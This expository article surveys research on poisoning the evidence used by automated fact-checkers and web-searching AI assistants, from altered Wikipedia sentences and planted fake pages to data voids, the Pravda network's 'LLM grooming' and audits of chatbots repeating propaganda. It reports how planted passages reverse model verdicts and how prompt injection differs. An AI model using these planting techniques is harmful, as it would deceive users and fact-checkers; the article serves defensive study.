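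This affects who could carry out each attack. To hide a fact, a saboteur must be able to edit every source containing it that the system searches. Removing Lindstrom's name from Wikipedia would achieve little against a system that also searched music magazines. To plant evidence, a saboteur only needs to publish it somewhere the system will search, which on the open web could be a new website. Abdelnabi and Fritz note that their result applies to the attacks they tried. A future attacker might hide a sentence without editing it, by adding others that the system ranks above it.

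### Looking for any agreement

Oddly, one false sentence can succeed even when the true one is plainly visible. Abdelnabi and Fritz found a possible explanation when they tried the reverse, planting evidence against true claims.

One of these claims was that Fox 2000 Pictures released the film *Soul Food*. The researchers wrote a false alternative, that Columbia Pictures had released it, and had a language model produce sentences supporting it. Three of these sentences reached KGAT's top five along with the original. They contradict both the claim and one another. In one, Columbia releases the film in 2012; in another, in 2009 as a prequel to *The Divergent Series*; and in the third, in 2004 on VHS. KGAT still labelled the claim "supported", and its confidence fell only from 0.96 to 0.86.

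Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest that this apparent resistance to false evidence may be the same weakness that makes planting work. They call it "Only Finding Waldo", after the picture books in which readers search a crowd for one character. If a model looks for any sentence that agrees with the claim and ignores those that disagree, it will accept the true claim about *Soul Food* as long as one genuine sentence supports it, and the false claim about Telemundo as soon as someone adds a sentence in its favour. This explanation is plausible because the models had not been trained on sets of evidence that contained contradictions.

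Du and colleagues also tested KGAT with ten sentences of evidence instead of five, only one of which was planted. Its accuracy on refuted claims fell by 23.7 points, compared with 23.9 with five sentences. The extra genuine text barely reduced the planted sentence's effect, though much of it may have been irrelevant to the claim.

The models' prior knowledge could explain part of the *Soul Food* result. All these systems use language models that had learned facts from large amounts of text, and Du and colleagues found signs that this knowledge affected the verdicts. Even when the systems had only fake articles to search, they did better on refuted claims than on unverifiable ones. KGAT may have kept its verdict because its language model had learned that Fox 2000 released the film. Claims about invented films would help separate the two explanations, but neither study used any.

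Abdelnabi and Fritz tested KGAT on 150 true claims. It labelled 91.3% of them "supported" with the normal evidence and 42.0% after the researchers removed the sentences that proved them. When they then added sentences meant to contradict the claims, the figure rose to 52.6%. A system that weighed contradictions properly should have labelled fewer claims "supported". But some of the planted sentences agreed with the claims or failed to contradict them, so the rise is only weak evidence that KGAT weighs contradictions poorly.

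Du and colleagues had even less success against true claims. They wrote 100 false alternatives by hand, and KGAT's accuracy rose from 92% to 93% after the attack. Part of the problem was Grover, which was given the false claim that the singer Bessie Smith could not sing and wrote about a kindergarten teacher of the same name who was due to perform at a football game. On these systems, planting was effective at getting false claims accepted but not at getting true ones rejected. Camouflaging worked better for stopping a system from confirming a true claim.

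### What the experiments leave out

FEVER claims are much simpler than those professional fact-checkers deal with. For example, anyone can look up which language Telemundo broadcasts in, and nobody is running a campaign about it. Many of the claims also depend on very few Wikipedia sentences, so the evidence is easy to hide or outweigh. A claim about a government's housing record might involve several datasets and a dispute about how to interpret them. Changing one sentence would probably do less damage to the checking of that claim, but the claim would also be harder for an automated system to check.

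Abdelnabi and Fritz tested only Wikipedia and acknowledge that fact-checkers usually consult many sources. Du and colleagues tested other sources. A system that checked claims about COVID-19 using Google Search results labelled 83.8% of the false claims correctly before they added fake articles and 69.4% afterwards. They also found large drops in three systems that checked scientific claims against research abstracts. Those collections were small, however, and the researchers always put the fakes straight into the collection without having to get them published or indexed.

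The language models involved are also old. KGAT relies on BERT, released in 2018, and some of the planted text came from GPT-2, released in 2019. Today's models can compare conflicting sources far better than KGAT could, but they can also write much more convincing fakes. The 2022 figures therefore can't predict how an AI assistant with web search would respond to planted evidence, but later researchers have tested this directly.

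Neither study measured whether anyone believed the false claims. Du and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out sentences that a machine had written. Three workers looked at five retrieved sentences for each of 1,000 claims. They found only 23.6% of the planted sentences, and just under half of the sentences they picked were planted. This suggests that the text looked ordinary, but a reader who does not notice that a machine wrote a sentence may still doubt what it says. Abdelnabi and Fritz used no human subjects. They left the effect on people to future work because it would be hard to stage such manipulations realistically and ethically and to account for what participants already knew.

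### Edits to the real Wikipedia

In the experiments, the altered sentences stayed in place. On the real Wikipedia, an attacker has to get past volunteers who watch for bad edits. Previous cases range from immediate failure to control of an entire language edition.

Abdelnabi and Fritz cite a medical edit as an example of planting, but the edit failed. In January 2013, a user proposed the more favourable description for Wikipedia's article on kyphoplasty, a back procedure. According to The Atlantic's *The Covert World of People Trying to Edit Wikipedia—for Pay* (2015), James Heilman, an emergency-room doctor and one of the site's most active medical editors, rejected the change because existing research didn't support it. The Signpost (2015), Wikipedia's volunteer newsletter, reports that Heilman was then drawn into a heated debate with employees of the medical company Medtronic. A fact-checker's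 tool could have found the altered sentence only by searching the article at the right moment, and the sentence may never have been visible to readers.

A more recent edit lasted longer. On 21 September 2026, an account called 4hgoat rewrote the Wikipedia article about Amish Shah, the Democratic candidate in a closely contested congressional district in Arizona. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists*, reports that the account removed a passage describing Shah as a "moderate Democrat" known for cooperating with the other party. In its place, the account wrote that Shah had taken part in a panel organised by the Democratic Socialists of America and had supported a public health insurance plan. A week later, it added that Shah's opponents had called the candidate a socialist.

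The rewrites stayed up in some form until an administrator restored the earlier wording on 8 October. People viewed the page about 10,800 times in those two and a half weeks. The edits combined Abdelnabi and Fritz's two goals by hiding evidence of Shah's moderation and adding evidence against it. They were subtler than the Telemundo rewrite because much of the new material was accurate. Shah had taken part in the panel, and Republicans were calling Shah's health plan socialist. A tool asked whether Shah had a reputation for bipartisanship might have found nothing on the page to confirm it, and its verdict would have been reasonable given what was left. There is no evidence that this happened to any fact-checker.

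Wikipedia's administrators have blocked 4hgoat and 12 other accounts as sockpuppets, extra accounts that someone uses while pretending to be a different person. By Mantzarlis's count, nine of them made 163 edits to pages connected with competitive races in the ten weeks before the midterm elections. The administrators reversed the changes to Shah's page a few weeks before the vote, but by then thousands of people had opened it.

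Public relations firms have tended to hide evidence rather than plant it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ), a British nonprofit newsroom, reported that the London firm Portland Communications had paid middlemen to alter its clients' Wikipedia pages without disclosing it. The clients included the state of Qatar, according to TBIJ's *To put it simply, it's hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia*. According to passages from the investigation quoted in Air Mail's *inside the wiki laundry*, the editors buried references to critical reporting before the 2022 World Cup, obscured mentions of a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen, and removed evidence that a billion-dollar philanthropic project had failed.

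Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) quotes its researcher Alberto Fittarelli as saying that "small Wikipedia edits punch above their weight" because hardly anyone notices them, and that they are very hard to undo once they have spread. This is plausible for obscure topics. Between 2012 and 2022, one editor of the Chinese Wikipedia wrote over 200 interconnected articles about invented episodes in medieval Russian history, and they lasted for years because few readers knew enough to object.

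A small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition of Wikipedia from at least 2011 to 2020. They had the power to remove bad edits, but they introduced far-right bias and falsehoods themselves and blocked editors who objected. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes the site's treatment of Jasenovac, a concentration camp that Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime ran during the Second World War. Between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp". It also gave the low death tolls put forward by Holocaust deniers the same weight as the work of historians.

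A tool that searched only Croatian Wikipedia could have retrieved that description and used it to support a false claim about the camp. The edit history wouldn't have helped a reader much, because the administrators decided what stayed. The group had far more control than an ordinary saboteur, but it could hide the facts in only one language. The English, German, French and Spanish editions all called Jasenovac a "concentration and extermination camp", so a reader who compared editions would have seen the discrepancy immediately.

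Kharazian and colleagues asked why the Serbian edition, which is roughly similar in size and age and faced similar threats, largely escaped a takeover. After interviewing members of both communities, they attributed the Croatian takeover to a combination of three things: people saw the Croatian edition as a valuable target, its early leadership was not very open to newcomers, and its editors relied more on personal relationships than on formal rules. With only two editions to compare, the researchers can't say how much each contributed. By 2020, after about a decade, other volunteers had got many of the administrators removed.

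People who can't get their material into Wikipedia can build an imitation of it. The Social Design Agency, the Russian company behind Doppelgänger, planned to do this on a large scale, according to 73 leaked files described in the Bloomberg article *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026). In a plan called Project 2026, the agency proposed a network of Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks in several languages to influence both people and AI chatbots. The agency could have edited these sites without anyone's permission, and no volunteers would have corrected them. This is planting by addition, which worked in the 2022 experiments even when the true evidence stayed in place. The files show what the agency intended, but not whether a search engine or chatbot ever used the sites as evidence.

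## False web pages and the AI assistants that cite them

Unlike Wikipedia, the open web has no volunteer editors to remove a false page, and an AI assistant with web search may find the page and use it. The assistant writes a fluent explanation with links, whereas KGAT only chose a label. One false sentence in that explanation can appear among accurate background from several other sites.

Web access has made chatbots more useful, but also more likely to repeat falsehoods. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, found that chatbots spread false information twice as often as they had a year earlier, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). During that year, AI companies connected their chatbots to the web and made them decline fewer questions. Answering more questions gives chatbots more chances to be wrong, so bad sources probably explain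 only part of the increase.

### Misleading a model without hidden instructions

Much of the research on the security of AI assistants deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page and the model follows it. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that attackers don't need instructions, because they can mislead a model with false or slanted information. Suppose an assistant is buying airline tickets. One website contains an instruction to ignore cheaper competitors, which a security filter might catch. Another falsely promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. The second page contains no command, so a filter that looks for commands won't catch it.

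To measure how often such attacks work, Schlichtkrull constructed 60 cases, ten each about charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. Claude Opus 4 drafted them, and Schlichtkrull edited the drafts to make them more plausible. In each case, a model acting as a research assistant received a misleading document, supposedly from a web search, and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. Schlichtkrull tested 19 models with the document alone, with a sentence refuting it, with a critical description of its source, and with both additions. The table shows the share of misleading documents that the models passed on.

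| Model | Document alone | With a fact-check | With a source warning | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.0% | 20.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| Average of all 19 models | 88.6% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 4.7% |

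Without either aid, Claude Sonnet 4 passed on the smallest share of the documents, and Command R+ tied with two other models for the largest. With both aids, only Command R+ still passed on more than 10%. The source warning worked better than the fact-check for every model, perhaps because it gives the model a reason to discard the whole document, while the fact-check leaves it with two conflicting statements.

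The subject made a big difference. On average, the unprotected models passed on 99.5% of the fake charity appeals, 90.0% of the political documents and 71.4% of the financial ones. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all ten healthcare documents and accepted all ten charity ones. Larger models weren't reliably better. The smallest Llama model passed on 78.3% of the documents, and the largest passed on 95.0%.

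The low figures on the right of the table depend on help that a real assistant may not have. Schlichtkrull wrote an accurate fact-check and source warning for each case and gave them to the model, but a real assistant would have to find them. Schlichtkrull notes that the best automated systems correctly verify only 60–65% of real-world claims, and that attackers can plant evidence in the sources those systems use. The experiment also included only misleading documents, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. Some models may have readily rejected any document that came with a warning, even an undeserved one.

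The models are from 2025 or earlier, and they had to judge a single document without searching for others. Later experiments have tested some newer models, and systems that do their own searching.

### Tests on systems that search for themselves

Some fact-checking systems now split a claim into smaller questions and look for evidence on each, which gives them some protection against planted evidence. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. An attacker might plant a passage in which Connery's friends confirm the letter. But a system that also checks where the story first appeared can find that it came from Scoopertino, a satirical website about Apple.

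He and colleagues tested two such systems, DEFAME and InFact, on real claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. Each claim had its own collection of evidence from Google searches, averaging about 823 items. The researchers kept only the claims that a system had correctly labelled "supported" or "refuted", which left 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact. They then added false passages and counted how many verdicts changed to the opposite.

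When planted passages equalled 8% of the genuine evidence, an older attack that did not account for the splitting of claims reversed 57.4% of a simpler system's verdicts, but only 42.4% of DEFAME's and 45.3% of InFact's. The attack by He and colleagues, which did account for splitting, reversed 42.4% of DEFAME's verdicts and 46.0% of InFact's with planted passages equal to just 1% of the genuine evidence, or about eight short passages per claim. At 8%, it reversed 63.6% and 59.9%, respectively.

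Eight planted passages among 800 had so much influence because the systems' searches picked them out. They made up 64.8% of the evidence that DEFAME retrieved, but only 25.4% of InFact's. InFact still reversed slightly more of its verdicts, so reducing the share of planted text may not be enough to protect a system.

Using the explanations that the systems gave for their original verdicts also raised the attack's success rate, by up to 12.4 percentage points when the attackers could plant only a few passages. This is awkward for fact-checkers, who need those explanations to check a verdict.

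The systems mainly ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and the researchers put the false passages directly into the collections. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-5, on artificial miniature internets where its researchers knew which pages were false. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% when one false page was at the top of the search results, even though the model could also reach true pages and search without limit. The models rarely searched further when sources conflicted and remained highly confident in their wrong answers.

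For most topics, getting a page to the top of search results is difficult. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) measured separately how often a system found planted text and how often it used that text. The researchers added about 13 words to the search-result excerpts of pages that ordinary users can write on, such as Reddit threads. When they altered one page, Co-STORM, a system that writes reports from web searches, found that page in 60.6% of cases. The planted content appeared in 30.7% of all its reports, or about half of those where Co-STORM had found the page.

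Even true documents can mislead a search system. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added accurate documents that answered a slightly different question from the user's. The systems' accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and by 17.3 points in the worst case. These effects are much smaller than those of false documents, but a fact-checker who verified the cited document would find nothing wrong with it. To catch the mistake, they would have to notice that the document answered a different question.

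Other manipulations affect what a person sees when checking the evidence. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) includes pages whose machine-readable text differs from what a visitor sees, so a person who opens the link finds nothing suspicious. It also covers groups of sources that agree but only appear to be independent. A fact-checker who wants a second source for a claim could find several among the assistant's links, all from the same person.

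### Why new claims are easy to plant

A false page has little competition in a data void, where reliable sources are scarce. Golebiewski and boyd discussed data voids in a 2019 report about search engines. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to chatbots that search the web.

Inventing a narrow claim creates a data void, because nobody else has had a reason to write about an event that didn't happen. In July 2026, Russia's defence ministry announced that its forces had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study for the Global Disinformation Index, reports that this was false and that only Russian state-aligned sites covered it. When the researchers asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken the village, its answers ranged from saying there was no evidence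 to a plain yes. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to the ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation, which is about as good an answer as the available sources allowed.

The researchers asked both models about other topics that mainstream media had barely covered. Claude repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral in 71%. These figures include answers, like Claude's about Volnoye, that repeated a claim without presenting it as true. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. That is about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's, which is still a lot for someone relying on them to check facts.

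In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The Decoder reported that six repeated the invented story as fact and that Perplexity cited social media posts as its sources.

Data voids can close once fact-checkers publish. DW reports that chatbots are more likely to fail on new false stories that are spreading quickly, and that they eventually retrieve fact checks of those stories. Those fact checks come too late for the person writing the first one, who has to use the assistant when it is least reliable. An audit based on already debunked claims will therefore probably underestimate the errors fact-checkers would encounter in their own work.

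The void may exist in only one language. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 AI tools on ten false claims favourable to China. When asked questions like those of typical users, the tools repeated the claims in 33% of answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the different sources available in the two languages.

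### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network, which repeats some of Operation Overload's fakes, is the main example in arguments about whether Russia is corrupting chatbots. NewsGuard told Axios (*Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025) that the network writes nothing itself and copies material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed aimed at chatbots more than human readers. Researchers call this "LLM grooming", the mass publication of propaganda in the hope that language models will absorb or retrieve it.

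The network has kept growing. NewsGuard counted 150 sites in early 2025 and nearly 300 active ones by May 2026. It estimated that they published 6.3 million articles in 2025, repeating 115 false claims. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), a report from a European network of fact-checkers, found that the sites had begun linking each new article to a copy on Telegra.ph, a free and anonymous publishing platform. This may keep the material available to search systems that block the network's own sites. Blocking Telegra.ph as well would remove a lot of legitimate writing.

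Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answer through a web search or through the text its developers used for training. There is less evidence for the training route. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers draw on. Among billions of pages, the archive held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The researchers wrote that "LLM training data has already been compromised", but they could not test whether a model had learned Pravda's articles, because the model they used, Llama 3.1, predates most of them. Llama 3.1 reproduced an article from the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word, but nothing from a Doppelgänger site with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, so a page in Common Crawl doesn't necessarily end up in a model.

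The dispute began with NewsGuard's audit of March 2025, which tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers. On 22 April, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, repeating each one several times, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all of the answers citing Pravda came from Copilot, and only four used a Pravda link to support disinformation.

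The studies used different prompts. NewsGuard puts each claim to a chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone trying to produce disinformation. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts, used obscure ones designed to get around safety filters, and counted some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* calls the loaded prompts "a feature, not a bug", because some users have an agenda. That is a fair point about the public, but fact-checkers are unlikely to ask for help writing propaganda. The neutral questions are the most relevant to them, and a combined figure doesn't show how the chatbots did on those.

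The low figures in the Harvard journal's study also have problems. Alyukov and colleagues had 416 answers but only 13 questions, so changing one question could have changed the result noticeably. Three of the questions concerned claims that major media had widely debunked, and none of the 96 answers to those cited Pravda. Five questions came from NewsGuard, including one about whether Zelenskyy had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and Pravda appeared in 9% of the answers to these. The remaining five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, and Pravda appeared in 12.5% of the answers to those. The AI companies may also have fixed some of the failures that NewsGuard had publicised a month earlier.

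Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations better than manipulation does. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. They also note that the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered it, whereas a campaign to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics.

These are reasonable arguments against widespread corruption of chatbots, but data voids and manipulation can work together. A network that copies everything will fill some voids without aiming at them, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that another campaign could target them deliberately. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, has also blamed the voids in his commentary *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. The two sides disagree mostly about how often ordinary users will see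 the results. For spear disinformation, answers to narrow questions matter most, and those were the questions on which the chatbots were vulnerable in both studies.

### The audits of 2026

Later audits have reported different rates. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that in a general test in January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time. In July, the think tank Demos published a study of claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six of the chatbots' answers supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them.

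NewsGuard also worked with the US broadcaster NPR on a test of 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran, without prompts written as if by propagandists. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the six chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. They were also less likely than ordinary search engines to leave a false claim unchallenged. NPR counted a search engine as failing when the only relevant results on the first page repeated the claim. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the search engines. A fact-checker who used a search engine instead of a chatbot might therefore see more unchallenged falsehoods.

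The largest and most reassuring study is Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026). It describes a system that generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and news about Ukraine and put them to five models. Fewer than 10% of the answers to the propaganda questions agreed with Kremlin narratives, and the share was even lower for ordinary news questions. Greene and Shapiro say earlier studies overstated the problem mainly because those studies were too small.

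| Audit | What it asked about | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions about Pravda claims, most of them narrow | 416 | 5% supported a false claim |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned Russian outlet | 3,000 | About 17% supported or amplified them |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 false claims from three governments or their allies | 180 | About 25% failed to debunk them |
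| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70% repeated a claim, and about 27% presented it as true |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Kremlin propaganda and general news about Ukraine | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives |

Sample size can't explain all of these differences. A large sample gives a more precise average for the questions in it, but if most of them concern well-covered subjects, the average is little help in predicting how an assistant will handle an invented story that only three websites have published. The audits also define failure differently. NPR counted an answer as a failure if it opened by accepting the claim and added doubts later, while GDI's 70% includes answers that warned the reader.

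In *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) tested Claude on a claim that Operation Overload had invented and 11 Pravda sites had spread. The claim was that Human Rights Watch had reported 450 Ukrainians dying each month while trying to cross the Tisza river to avoid the draft. When the researchers asked a question that assumed the claim was true, Claude confirmed the figure and linked to Pravda's Slovak site and a 2024 RT article. The RT article said that 45 men had died in the river and did not contain the monthly figure.

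Marchl and colleagues found that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in three of 20 answers to typical users' questions, and they describe a sharp increase in its use of Russian state-affiliated sources since earlier audits. Three answers are too few to establish a trend, but they do show that a fake video can lead to a cited verdict. Another false claim in that audit came from a fake video with the logo of the French magazine *Le Point*. It claimed the magazine had reported that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally after medical treatment. Marchl and colleagues published their correction on 4 May. In mid-July, when NewsGuard's researchers put the claim to Meta AI for NPR's test, the assistant still attributed the story to *Le Point* and didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

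## Why evidence that can be inspected can still mislead

When Claude repeated the invented figure about deaths in the Tisza river, it gave two links that anyone could have opened. Designers of fact-checking software often present such openness as a safeguard. *TRUST Agents* (2026), which describes a group of AI models that work together to check news claims, warns that people may trust such a system too much and recommends letting them "inspect the evidence behind each output". *Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking of Out-of-Context Images via Online Resources* (2021) offers "an inspectable and assistive tool" for similar reasons. Its researchers did not test the tool on poisoned search results.

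Inspection is a weak safeguard against a source that someone wrote for the tool to find, because that source really does support the claim.

### Six questions about a source

Before relying on a source, a fact-checker needs to know six things:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it say what the tool attributes to it?
3. Does it bear on the claim?
4. Is it true?
5. Is it independent of the other sources?
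6. What is missing from it, or from the set of sources?

A checker who reads only the displayed passage can answer only the questions about attribution and relevance, and even the answer about attribution is reliable only if the tool copied the passage correctly. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* that AI systems sometimes invent quotations that do not appear on the cited page. The checker has to look beyond the passage to answer the other four questions.

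The Tisza claim shows the limits of reading the cited sources. Anyone who read the RT article would have seen that it did not support the figure. But the Pravda page presumably did contain the claim, so reading it would have seemed to confirm Claude's answer. The reader would have had to check with Human Rights Watch to discover that it had never reported the figure. They would also have needed to know that Pravda copies Russian state media, or the two links would have looked like separate sources.

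A system can give many more supported answers than true ones, even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backs each answer with a quotation from a web page. The researchers tested it on questions from TruthfulQA, which are designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters who saw the answers with their quotations judged 59.3% plausible and supported. In a separate assessment, raters saw the same answers without the quotations but with a list of correct and incorrect answers, and judged only 22.2% truthful and informative.

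When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page containing the company's slogan. The quotation is real and on topic, but the answer is false if taken literally. The example shows that an answer can be supported by its quoted evidence and still be false. It doesn't show that the quotation fooled the raters, whose comments suggest they knew the answer wasn't literally true.

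Menick and colleagues also note that a system that must quote a source is at a disadvantage when the truth is that nothing happened. For example, it cannot find a quote for the correct answer that Red Bull cannot make wings grow, because no web page contains that statement. Data voids around invented events arise for the same reason.

Schlichtkrull argues that readers generally can't tell true claims from false ones by their wording, and cites research in which human experts did no better than chance at detecting malicious intent this way. Spelling mistakes and an odd web address reveal some fakes, but a competent forger can avoid both.

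Omissions are even harder to notice because nothing on the page shows that something is missing. Schlichtkrull counts it as an attack to leave out details or present only one side, even if every remaining sentence is accurate. For instance, a fact-checker who reads a single medical study may not know that several later studies failed to replicate it.

An automated system can also give readers a one-sided selection of evidence when nobody has planted anything. In 2021, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues used people's ratings of answers to train *WebGPT*, an OpenAI system that browsed the web and cited what it found. They warn that this rewards the system for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't represent the evidence fairly.

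*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) proposes that a citation should represent the document accurately, be relevant, cover the answer's key points and reflect how the system reached the answer. It acknowledges that a correctly cited document may contain false information, so a citation to a false document can meet these standards. A citation can also mislead by failing the last criterion. If a model answers from memory and then finds a page that agrees, the reader is inspecting a page that had no influence on the verdict.

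### How much a supporting source is worth

A supporting source is good evidence only if it would be unlikely to turn up for a false claim. The philosopher Don Fallis applies this idea to video in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* and argues that convincing fakes reduce the information that genuine videos carry. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains the argument with Fallis's example of the venomous coral snake, whose colouring is a useful warning unless harmless king snakes with similar colouring live in the same area. Harris extends the argument to news reports, photographs and scientific papers.

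Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose a fact-checker has 100 true claims and 100 false ones and can't tell them apart, so each has a 50% chance of being true. A tool finds a supporting source for 80 of the true claims and, because of honest errors, for 5 of the false ones. If the tool shows a source for a claim, the probability that the claim is true is:

80 / (80 + 5) ≈ 94%

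Now suppose that an adversary plants a supporting source for 60 of the false claims. Honest errors still produce one for 5% of the other 40, which is 2 claims. The tool therefore finds support for 62 false claims, and the probability becomes:

80 / (80 + 62) ≈ 56%

The fact-checker sees the same kind of passage in both cases and may read it just as carefully, but the passage is strong evidence in the first case and little better than chance in the second.

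Looking for more sources, the usual advice, can fail when an adversary plants them together. If three honest, independent sources each support 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones, all three will support 51.2% of true claims (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) but only 0.0125% of false ones (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). When half of all claims are true, a claim supported by all three is more than 99.9% likely to be true. If the adversary instead plants all three together for 60% of the false claims, that probability falls to about 46%.

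The resulting probability is below the 50% the fact-checker started with, so the agreement counts slightly against the claim. This is because all three honest sources cover a true claim only about half the time, while the adversary supplies all three for every false claim they target.

Planting doesn't have to be this common to matter. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts.

| Share of false claims with planted support | Probability the claim is true, given one source | Given three agreeing sources |
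|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.1% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 89.1% | 91.1% |
| 20% | 76.9% | 71.9% |
| 60% | 56.3% | 46.0% |

With planting at 1%, a single source provides almost as much evidence as before, but the chance that a claim with three agreeing sources is false rises from about 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 50. Coordinated planting therefore does the most damage when several sources agree, which is when a fact-checker would normally feel most confident.

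These results assume that the adversary never plants support for true claims, that the tool always finds what they plant, and that the fact-checker can't distinguish it from honest material. The percentages are how confident a fact-checker should be if they know how common planting is. Someone who doesn't know about the planting will remain 94% or 99.98% confident.

The fact-checker does better under looser assumptions. If they could recognise and disregard half of the planted sources, a single remaining source would give about 70% instead of 56%. Harris makes the related point that a fake threatens knowledge only if it convinces the person looking at it. A snake expert, for example, can still tell the two species apart.

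Harris also argues that fakes make a video less trustworthy only if they are relevant to it. Deepfakes of politicians, for example, don't make a video of a friend's birthday party less trustworthy. The 60% row is therefore of little use for an ordinary claim, such as which year a bridge opened, but is more realistic for a claim that a well-funded campaign wants people to believe. No one has measured the real rate for either kind of claim.

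This also hurts honest publishers, because the 56% applies to every supporting source the fact-checker can't distinguish from a plant, including all the genuine ones. In Harris's view, a high enough probability of fakes has this effect even if none exist. Rejecting everything isn't a solution, because it also means giving up many true beliefs.

Sources can lack independence without any deception. If a second website copies whatever the first one publishes, finding the claim on both leaves its probability at 94%, whereas two independent sources would raise it to 99.6%. Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023) warn in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* that a tool that displays many documents without explaining where they came from may lead people to judge a claim by the number of documents alone.

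A source that depends on another can still add support for a claim, and *When experts disagree* (2006), a philosophy paper on how non-experts should weigh expert opinion, rejects the general principle that it never does. An editor who repeats a news agency's report only after phoning a witness adds support, because the call would have stopped some false reports. But three pages that one person wrote to support the same hoax have had no such check.

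### How average accuracy hides targeted claims

A newsroom choosing a tool will probably want to know how often it is right. Suppose it checks 1,000 claims, and adversaries have planted evidence for 20 of them. The tool is right on 95% of the 980 ordinary claims and 40% of the targeted ones:

(0.95 × 980 + 0.40 × 20) / 1,000 = (931 + 8) / 1,000 = 93.9%

Without the attack, the tool would be right on 95% of all claims. The attack makes it wrong on most of the targeted claims but lowers its overall accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points, which could easily pass for normal variation.

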